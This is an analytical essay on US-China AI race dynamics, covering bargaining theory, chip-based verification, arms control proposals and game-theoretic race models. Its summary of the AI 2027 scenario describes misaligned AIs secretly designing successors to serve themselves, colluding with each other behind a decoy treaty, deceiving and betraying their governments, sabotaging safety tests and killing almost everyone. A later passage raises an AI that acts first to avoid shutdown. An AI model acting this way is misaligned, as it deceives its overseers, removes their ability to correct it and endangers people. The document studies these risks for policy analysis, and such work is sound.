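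Kreps warns that AI systems sometimes produce false statements even when their inputs are sound, and that one such error could pass through several steps of a decision and cause an escalation nobody wanted. Governments could also rely on the forecasts too heavily or treat them as neutral truth, so that those sharing a system all make the same mistake. She wants militaries to start testing early and to agree on what to do when a system fails, much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft. But aircraft records draw on thousands of flights, and there have been too few nuclear crises to provide comparable evidence. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, expects decisions to go to war to be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, for much the same reason.

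Rivals may also distrust each other's models. Kreps accepts that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage in modelling crises or deceiving opponents. She proposes small steps that each side can check. This is sensible, but the models may still disagree when their forecasts matter most. If an American system estimates the chance of an American victory at 0.7 and a Chinese system estimates it at 0.4, the two governments still disagree about the odds, as they did without the systems. They may be even less willing to compromise, since each now has a superhuman forecaster supporting its view. A government that did trust its rival's model would give the rival a very good way to bluff.

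Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger because competitors cut corners on safety. Bargaining theory gives another reason for concern. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war by making bargaining break down, and a multi-year version of Fearon's model shows why.

Suppose that each year's control of the territory is worth 90 per cent as much as the previous year's. If the first year is worth 1, holding all of the territory for ever is worth 10, and B's war cost of 0.15 of that total is 1.5. If A's chance of winning will jump from 0.5 now to 0.9 next year, B can expect 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 from fighting now. B therefore fights, because the most A can offer is the whole territory for this year, worth 1. By next year A will be strong enough to demand everything.

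If A's chance instead rises by five points a year for eight years, fighting now is still worth 3.5 to B. Fighting next year will be worth 3.0, so A cannot push B below that next year, and 3.0 next year is worth 2.7 today. A can make up the missing 0.8 by leaving B 80 per cent of the territory this year, and can make similar but smaller concessions in later years. B still ends up just as weak, but it never gains by attacking.

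A fast transition therefore shortens the period of uncertainty and makes any shift in power more sudden. On this account, such a transition would be safe if both powers advanced together, so that neither gained much power relative to the other. Kreps's argument is more convincing for that kind of transition than for one that a single country completes first.

### Verification built into the chips

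Training the most powerful AI systems takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can physically examine. In *Part III* of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe adding a second, "guarantee" processor to each chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would let the owner prove facts about what the chip has done and will do.

For example, if the United States and China agreed not to train any system with more than a certain amount of computing power, the guarantee processors could record how much each training run used and report only whether it stayed within the limit. This would help with the problem of private information. A stricter version could also block runs that broke the rules, which would help with commitment, because a state that later became stronger would find it harder to use its own chips for forbidden purposes.

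China would have to believe that an American guarantee processor had no hidden way in. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards on purpose, so this is a reasonable worry. Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways round it:

- The two sides could review an existing open design together and demand a reason for every choice in it.
- They could design a new one jointly.
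- Each chip could carry two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs differed.
- Each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, so that the builder would want them to be hard to break into.

By their illustrative figures, duplicating the parts might raise the added cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent, which would be cheap if it prevented a war.

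Somebody would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident inspectors from each bloc, and testing by someone other than the manufacturer. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If p is now the share of devices sampled and n is the number that a cheat has altered, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

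Sampling one device in a thousand gives a 63 per cent chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 altered chips, and a 95 per cent chance of discovering a batch of 3,000. This protects well against a secret project to train a large model, which needs many chips, but poorly against theft. A cheat might need only one altered device to copy a finished model out of the system, and the sample would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching that device.

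The chips would not cover everything, because a state might hoard older chips that have no guarantee processor or run a secret factory. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to keep looking for both, as they do for nuclear programmes. AI would also help, since it could compare satellite photographs, electricity use and shipping records on a scale that human analysts can't manage.

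Several proposals for slowing AI depend on verification of this kind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research until development could go ahead safely. They treat verification as essential because the parties don't trust each other. Talks between Washington and Beijing are not close to producing such an agreement.

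### The case that AI suits arms control badly

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, think most plans to control AI by treaty will fail. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because of two problems that make each other worse. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so inspectors have to examine them very closely to tell them apart. AI is also part of nearly everything a modern state does, so such close inspection reveals a great deal about the state's economy and armed forces.

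Nuclear inspections avoid the second difficulty because an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. But an inspector who could read the code, data and deployment plans behind a country's leading AI models might learn how to defeat its army. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, at least for the general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks.

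Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that inspectors have no instrument for detecting harmful tendencies in an AI system comparable to the ones they used on Soviet missiles. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, and any trained expert could check the measurement. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have not yet produced evidence that everyone in the field would accept.

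Guarantee processors partly answer this objection, because an inspector does not need to see the code if a chip can prove that a training run stayed under a limit. But the chip can prove compliance only with rules about computing, such as a cap on how much a run uses or a requirement that a certain test take place. A run that stays within the limit might still produce a planner for submarine warfare. The approach looks better suited to slowing the race to superintelligence, where the amount of computing is a fair guide to the danger, than to keeping AI out of weapons.

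Vaynman and Volpe want to make military uses of AI easier to recognise without restricting general AI. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set standards for AI in weapons. Military systems might have to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on distinctive chips or isolated networks, and produce explanations of their decisions that a person could follow. Members would audit each other and share advanced military AI only with countries that accepted the rules. The proposal is based on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and restrict sales to outsiders.

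Policy can make a weapon recognisable, as happened with long-range missiles during the Cold War. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed their missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos and launched the space rockets from above ground. Anyone with a satellite could then tell the two apart, although neither country had made the change to help inspectors.

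Companies might join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and can insist on certified products, and firms would usually rather help write the rules than be shut out. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

A country could cheat by leaving the watermark off a military system, so an unmarked system is not necessarily civilian. The cartel would therefore still need audits and would still face some of the secrecy problem it was meant to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe say that for the scheme to work, any secret lead must be short, cheating must not bring a large advantage, and the first country to reach AGI must not be able to eliminate its rivals. They think these conditions will probably hold because the leading powers are advancing at a similar pace. If they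 are right, a cartel could make the years before superintelligence considerably safer. But their conditions assume that no country can gain a decisive strategic advantage, so the cartel offers little help if a superintelligence can provide one.

### A peace treaty to constrain a militarised superintelligence

In *Optimising Peace Through a Universal Global Peace Treaty to Constrain the Risk of War from a Militarised Artificial Superintelligence* (2022), Elias Carayannis and John Draper propose restraining war itself through a universal treaty that would help end existing wars and prevent new ones, along with a separate convention on cyberweapons and AI. They worry that a state could wage war with a superintelligence to seek world domination, or that the superintelligence could wage war on its own behalf. They hope the treaty would influence the states building superintelligence, and perhaps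 the machine as well, if it came to value peace and saw some use in following established norms.

The United Nations Charter already forbids states to attack each other, but a commitment problem makes that promise hard to keep. A treaty could still help if breaking it led to sanctions or lost allies. In the earlier example, B gains 0.35 by fighting now and can get at most 0.20 by waiting. The penalties would have to double B's losses from war, from 0.15 to 0.30, to make waiting as good as fighting, even if A later offered B the best terms A could accept. Penalties that large are hard to impose on a great power.

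There is even less reason to hope that a treaty would influence the machine. A superintelligence that already wanted peace would have little need of a treaty. One that did not might comply while it was weak enough to be punished, then ignore the treaty once nobody could punish it.

### Treaties negotiated by machines: *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues imagined what might happen if AI systems negotiated the treaty themselves. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is a few months ahead of a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In late 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee votes six to four on how to respond, and the story has a separate ending for each result.

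In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. China offers large concessions for a pause, but the American president refuses because his side is winning. Each country's AI then persuades its generals that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm very quickly.

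In 2029, the two sides make peace and agree to replace their AIs with Consensus-1, which the American and Chinese systems design together and which is supposed to help both countries flourish. Inspectors watch as it replaces the old systems on the chips. But the agreement is a real compromise only between the two misaligned AIs, and Consensus-1 serves them. In 2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

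The treaty fails even though it solves the problems that bargaining theory identifies. The two AIs know each other's strength, and they overcome the commitment problem by building an enforcer that neither can later overrule. Inspectors can also confirm which system is running, but they can't confirm its goals. Fearon's model treats each state as a single actor, so it doesn't account for a negotiator that makes a deal to benefit itself at its own country's expense.

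In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to stop and investigate. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and trains new systems that must reason in readable English, so that people can spot bad intentions and correct them. Meanwhile, the American government gathers half the world's AI computing power into one project. By April 2028, this leads to Safer-4, a superintelligence aligned with its American overseers, while the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is not aligned with anyone in China.

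The Americans suspect this, and the two governments try something close to the inspections described above. Safer-4 designs tests for China to run in its own data centres. China has older models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. But DeepCent-2 has effectively been in charge of security there, so the Americans ask whether it might have sabotaged the tests, and the talks make no progress.

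DeepCent-2 then secretly offers to betray its own government. The two machines agree that Safer-4 will control most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. They also write a decoy public treaty that gives both governments practically everything they want. Consensus-1, a jointly built AI on hardware that can run nothing else, enforces both the public treaty and the secret one.

This treaty turns out well for the Americans because their negotiator is on their side. China's leaders sign it without knowing its real terms. The ending also assumes that researchers can align a superintelligence within months, while racing, and that no war breaks out before the deal. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend this ending as a plan. They say it was harder to write than the other ending because they were trying to reach a good outcome.

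The scenario shows how a treaty could pass every check in the hardware proposals and still fail. It is not evidence that any of these events will happen, and some of its many details are almost certainly wrong.

The scenario's dates have changed several times. At publication, the median estimates for when such AI would arrive ranged from 2028 to 2035. They later moved to the early 2030s for AI that codes on its own and to 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding back from late 2029 to mid-2028. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project judged that the world was moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, full automation of coding would come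 in mid-2027.

Politics has diverged from the scenario more than technology has. The same update found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does there. In early 2026, the project wrote a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two other companies trail OpenBrain by only a month. With several companies so close together, a treaty between two governments and their AIs would leave out some of the parties that matter.

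Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves recommend that people make the deal before AI systems are able to. In July, Axios reported on their plan to delay superintelligence, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Rodriguez and Cox describe its main element as a verified agreement between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a cautious decade of work on alignment. The plan's main advantage over the treaties in *AI 2027* is timing, because the governments would agree while neither was far ahead and while their own experts could still understand what they were signing.

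## Mathematical models of races to build powerful AI

A treaty made before anyone is far ahead will last only if each side prefers keeping it to racing. Since 2013, researchers have used simple mathematical models to work out when competitors would rush rather than take care. The models leave out most of what a government must consider, but they make it fairly easy to see which assumptions lead to a race.

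### Safety and speed in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

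A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. By going just below that level, the follower would win and could expect a payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower therefore holds back as long as

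s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. The chance of disaster is whatever remains, 1 − D/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of at most 0.4 and still win, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If it falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and the chance is zero. The follower loses in all three cases, but the more risk it would accept to win, the less careful the leader can be.

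Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Their result also seems to support a country seeking a large lead so that it can be careful, but the teams in this model start with their leads instead of racing to get them, and a follower can't respond by attacking.

### More teams and more information

The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, teams tend to differ a lot in capability, and a team gains relatively little by cutting precautions.

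If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). With e = 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero for two teams, 33 per cent for three and 60 per cent for five.

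More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and finds that splitting an industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a certain market size, the firms in the model race even though they can expect to lose by reaching AGI.

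The effect of information is more surprising. For two teams, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when no team knows its own skill or anyone else's. Teams that know they are almost level realize that a tiny cut in safety could decide the race, so each keeps cutting. If teams already know their own skill, telling them about each other's raises the risk in the first column but lowers it in the second, where enmity is lower and skill matters less.

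This seems to contradict Kreps's case for a fast, visible race, partly because Kreps worries about wars that start by misjudgement, while *Racing to the Precipice* models only accidents. The governments she describes can also react to what they see, whereas the teams in the model choose their safety levels once and can't make a deal. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy could make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements. In the introduction to the collection that contains Kreps's essay, the editors expect the argument over speed to depend largely on whether competition makes developers careless and whether it makes them more secretive.

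### Rivals who can respond to each other

Models in which the players can react give more support to openness. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed whenever they like. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race, or advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. They wrote the model for companies but think it may also apply to the United States and China.

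A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest version, disaster occurs at a constant rate λ whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is smaller than this, they can't sustain pacing, because both are better off racing. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. If λ is larger than that, a firm is better off slowing down even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing is unstable. Between these two values, either racing or pacing can be sustained, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

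With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If g, the rate at which safety knowledge advances, were 0.9, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, which is encouraging because a country can speed it up without anyone's permission.

Restraint is harder when secrecy delays each firm's view of the other's progress. With g = 0.5 and a one-year delay, a firm that cheated throughout the delay would be half a year of full-speed progress ahead before its rival noticed. At moderate levels of risk, pacing is stable only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

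Faster detection doesn't always help, however. In a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that disaster strikes when technology crosses an unknown threshold and that a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster. But if the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, somewhat faster detection can remove the possibility that both stop early, because each firm then prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Very fast detection solves this problem, because a firm that stops first knows the other will soon follow.

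Knowing who is ahead can make a race worse, but knowing that a rival has slowed down can help end it. A guarantee processor that reports only whether a country has stayed under a computing limit would show whether a rival has slowed down without revealing much about who is ahead. The test results and training figures that Kreps wants governments to see would reveal both.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

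*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a single decision. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into managing risks. One country is certain to develop AGI first, and it receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. The countries are equally likely to be first if they make the same choice. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to x.

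Suppose that A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Both careful | It accelerates alone | It is careful alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 against a careful rival, and 5 instead of 3 against an accelerating one. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although they would have got 6 by taking care. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, accelerating against a careful rival no longer pays, so two careful countries can stay that way. They now face a coordination game, in which each wants to do whatever the other does. In general, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

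(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before it counts the risk. In the example it is 2.

Even in the coordination game, the best response to a rival that accelerates is to accelerate too, no matter how large c is. The model makes the strong assumption that both countries incur c as soon as either one accelerates, so a careful country can't reduce the danger, even by winning. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a careful winner prevents the disaster.

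In the repeated version, AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose each earns 1 per round when both are careful and 0.8 when both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5. Let c be 1, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If each country had to pick one pace and keep to it, both would accelerate. But each can also use a threat that game theorists call a grim trigger, staying careful until the other accelerates and then accelerating for good.

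If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the threat deters cheating, because keeping the agreement is worth 15 to each country over the whole game and breaking it is worth about 13. If the chance is 50 per cent, keeping the agreement is worth 7 and breaking it is worth 7.15, so each country has a reason to cheat. With these payoffs, the agreement fails if the chance per round is above about 43 per cent.

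The closer AGI seems, the less time remains to punish a country that breaks the agreement. Abraham and colleagues hold the chance of AGI arriving constant, but governments would probably see it rising. If they expected the agreement to collapse next year, the threat of punishment would already deter them less this year. The threat also works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated, which is why the report recommends verification.

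In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) found repeated play much less reassuring. In the model, the United States and China can sabotage each other, and in a single round both do, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes made the rivalry less stable. Cooperation became possible under some conditions when Root included dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse and misalignment.

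Some models make a race almost inevitable by the way they define a country's interests. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a security score equal to its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The rationale is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misalignment is a later one. But the score contains no term for a disaster, so a country can only lose by pausing. This omission leads to the paper's conclusion that both countries will cut alignment work to the minimum, because preventing a disaster is the main reason to do that work.

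### Four strategic worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to show that a pause can be in a state's own interest. Critics of a ban on superintelligence often assume instead that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper's model has a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state does. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent partly on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more.

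A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. W is the winner's advantage, so when W = 1 a safe loss is worth nothing. The capability gap is Δ, and σ measures technological uncertainty. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

With no gap between them, each state has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = 0.15/σ. If σ is 0.1, the odds rise about 4.5 times, and the chance of winning for a state level with its rival rises from 50 to 82 per cent.

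For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the payoffs at three values of C are:

| C | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does best by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. When C is 10, in the world they call Safe Harmony, each state pauses even if its rival races, because the extra chance of winning isn't worth the added risk of catastrophe. When C is 5, in the world they call Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

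A state will join a pause if C is above

(W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1

and will pause even against a racing rival if C is above

(0.85W / 0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1

where q is its chance of losing when both make the same choice. In the example, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. There is a wide range between them in which a treaty could help, because both states would keep a pause that neither would begin alone.

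The fourth world, Subversion, occurs when one state is well ahead. If the gap is 0.2 and C is 2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The laggard would have only a 12 per cent chance of winning if both paused, and racing raises it to 38 per cent. The frontrunner still pauses because racing too would raise the chance of catastrophe from about 6 per cent to 15 per cent. Such a laggard would need something in return for pausing, such as a share of the benefits.

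The thresholds are quite sensitive to the inputs. Doubling σ lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, so uncertainty makes a pause more attractive. If racing carried a 30 per cent risk instead of 15 per cent, a state would join a mutual pause at a C of 0.6 but wouldn't pause alone until C reached about 21. The second figure is so high because the model treats extra risk as extra speed, which makes a more reckless rival harder to beat. In reality, a careless project might be no faster than a careful one.

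The model's definition of a "pause" also makes a moratorium look more attractive than it should. When both states pause, one of them still wins, with no chance of catastrophe and no penalty for the delay. A real moratorium might last decades and end without a superintelligence, which would appeal much less to an ambitious government. A government that expected only survival from a pause would need a larger C to agree to one.

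Roussel and colleagues think states are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful than they used to, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023. These show that people are more worried, but C measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning. If a government becomes both more frightened of AI and more eager to have it first, C may hardly change.

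### Competing companies and a pause that gets harder to keep

Most of these models treat a state as one person with settled preferences. Roussel and colleagues recognise this as a problem and give the example of an American president, who may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interests. Companies within a state also compete with each other.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing labs. In the model, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outdoes top human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule limiting the computing power each lab spends on making its AI more capable would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. One lab slowing down alone would achieve much less. If the labs still raced, making each spend a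 quarter of its computing power on safety, up from a twentieth, would reduce the chance only to about 54 per cent.

These figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The comparison between policies is more useful. Governments that let their companies race and only audit their safety work may get much less protection than they expect, since each company still gains by going faster.

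Gan also found that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published every advance immediately, because none could get ahead. This goes further than telling rivals who is winning, which leaves the lead in place. In practice, labs would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would benefit from what they published.

A verified pause between countries has a different weakness, because chips and data centres keep accumulating during it. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheated would progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies this problem in plans such as the one in *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China would stop advancing AI in 2035 and start again in 2040. In Gan's example, a follower that starts six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, but after two years of the pause it would need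 less than six. As the pause continues, the other side has less time to notice and respond, and must spend more on monitoring.

In the example, the pause remains worthwhile for both countries for 18.9 months. If they also did matched, verified safety research, it would last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8, still well short of five years. Doubling the cost of monitoring would make the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan assumed the countries' payoffs, so the exact durations mean little, but the mechanism is convincing. An agreement that stops research while letting chips accumulate becomes easier to break, and one that also limited new chips should last longer.

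### The missing manager

Most of the models also give every player the same correct estimate of the danger. In practice, governments disagree about the danger, and each may believe that its own system would be the safe one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts with two identical players whose safety research improves at a fixed rate. It proposes letting each player choose how much to invest in that research, so one may face a lower risk of misalignment than the other, and links this difference to what it calls the "Saviour's Trap". A government that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's can see winning the race as a way to protect the world, and if both governments think this, concern about safety gives each a reason to race.

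The models are therefore better for testing arguments than for predicting what states will do. The four-worlds model, for example, casts doubt on the claim that a race between two equal powers is inevitable. In its base case, a race is no longer inevitable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6 times the value of winning, and most governments would surely consider human extinction worse than that. But the model can't show that leaders would believe the 15 per cent figure, or that they would trust each other enough to pause.

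These models are also hard to use for judging a superintelligent protector, because they usually end when someone builds the machine. Gan's model of competing labs comes closest to including one. It assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts, for example because a system still under human control can help align its successors. That assumption includes much of what supporters of a protector need to prove, and the model leaves out how rival states would react to the winner.

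The RAND model gives a rough idea of how a protector would change the incentive to race. Protecting every country equally would add the same amount to A and B, so the incentive would stay the same, because it depends only on the difference between them. If the winner promised to share its other advantages too, the difference would shrink. In the earlier example, raising B from 2 to 7 reduces the gain from accelerating alone from 2 to 0.75. That is less than the cost of 1, so two careful countries could stay careful.

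However, that promise would face Fearon's commitment problem. If rivals expected the protector to serve only the country that built it, B would fall, and they would have even more reason to race.

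## Strategic analysis and nuclear history on whether rivals would wait

A state that is losing a race can also try to wreck the leader's project. Governments have considered this before. In 1963, the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about stopping China from getting the atomic bomb, and in 1964 the Johnson administration decided against a unilateral attack on China's nuclear sites. China tested a bomb that October. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them, so an attack on either one's AI programme would be far more dangerous.

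### Why a race could defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the case for an American crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence. They accept the assumptions behind that case for the sake of argument and ask what follows.

The case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which would have to include overcoming other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It also assumes that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. On these assumptions, the Chinese government would see an American project as a threat to its existence and have good reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. A full nuclear war would be as bad for China as losing the race, but Beijing might believe it could keep an attack with cyberweapons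 or conventional missiles from escalating into one.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to race without much risk of war, and each undermines the reason for racing. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be trying to build it first. The United States might keep its project secret, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Or China might hold back from war because it expected to win the race, in which case the United States could well lose.

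The assumptions also make it harder to keep control of the machine. A lead in AI is decisive only if the system improves very suddenly, because otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene. People are also most likely to lose control during a sudden jump, and a machine that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's too. Even if people kept control, whoever commanded the machine would have more power at home than courts and elections could easily check.

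This is a strong argument against anyone who firmly holds both assumptions. The argument is weaker if China understands superintelligence well enough to compete but is too unsure of its effects to risk a war, which seems fairly likely. But that uncertainty might not last if one country's AI began to improve itself very quickly.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma, much like Roussel and colleagues' "Trust" world, in which each holds back if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification than Vaynman and Volpe because they would ban only superintelligence projects, which they expect to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, because companies now use the AI they sell to the public to help develop its successors, so a superintelligence project might look much like an ordinary AI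 business.

Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but they don't assume that a decisive advantage is possible. They cite Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues that espionage could make any lead short-lived. A war could start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Hacking could make such a crisis worse, because if each side has secretly broken into the other's command systems, both may go to war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues describe the risk of losing control as a security dilemma between people and the machine. People fear that it will gain the upper hand, and it expects them to shut it down, so each has a reason to act first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

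The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the danger of misalignment. He argues that the United States should build a lead large enough that it can later give up part of it to spend time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China stays passive while the gap widens and Washington cares enough about safety to slow down. Both conditions are doubtful, because a large lead is what would frighten China most, and a government that has taken great risks to get ahead may not want to slow down once it is ahead.

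### How sabotage is supposed to keep the peace

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that rivals would not wait, and they hope to turn this into a source of stability. Under MAIM, a state's spies and hackers would watch the leading AI projects abroad. If China learned that an American project was close to an intelligence explosion, it would have a reason to stop the project, because the Americans might lose control and put China in danger, or keep control and be able to dominate China.

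Chinese sabotage of an American AI project would probably start covertly. An insider or a hacker could corrupt the training data, or the numerical weights that store what a model has learned, so that the finished system performed badly. If that failed, China could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, followed by threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. The United States would expect all this and see little point in rushing to build something that China would ruin, and the threat of American sabotage would restrain China in the same way.

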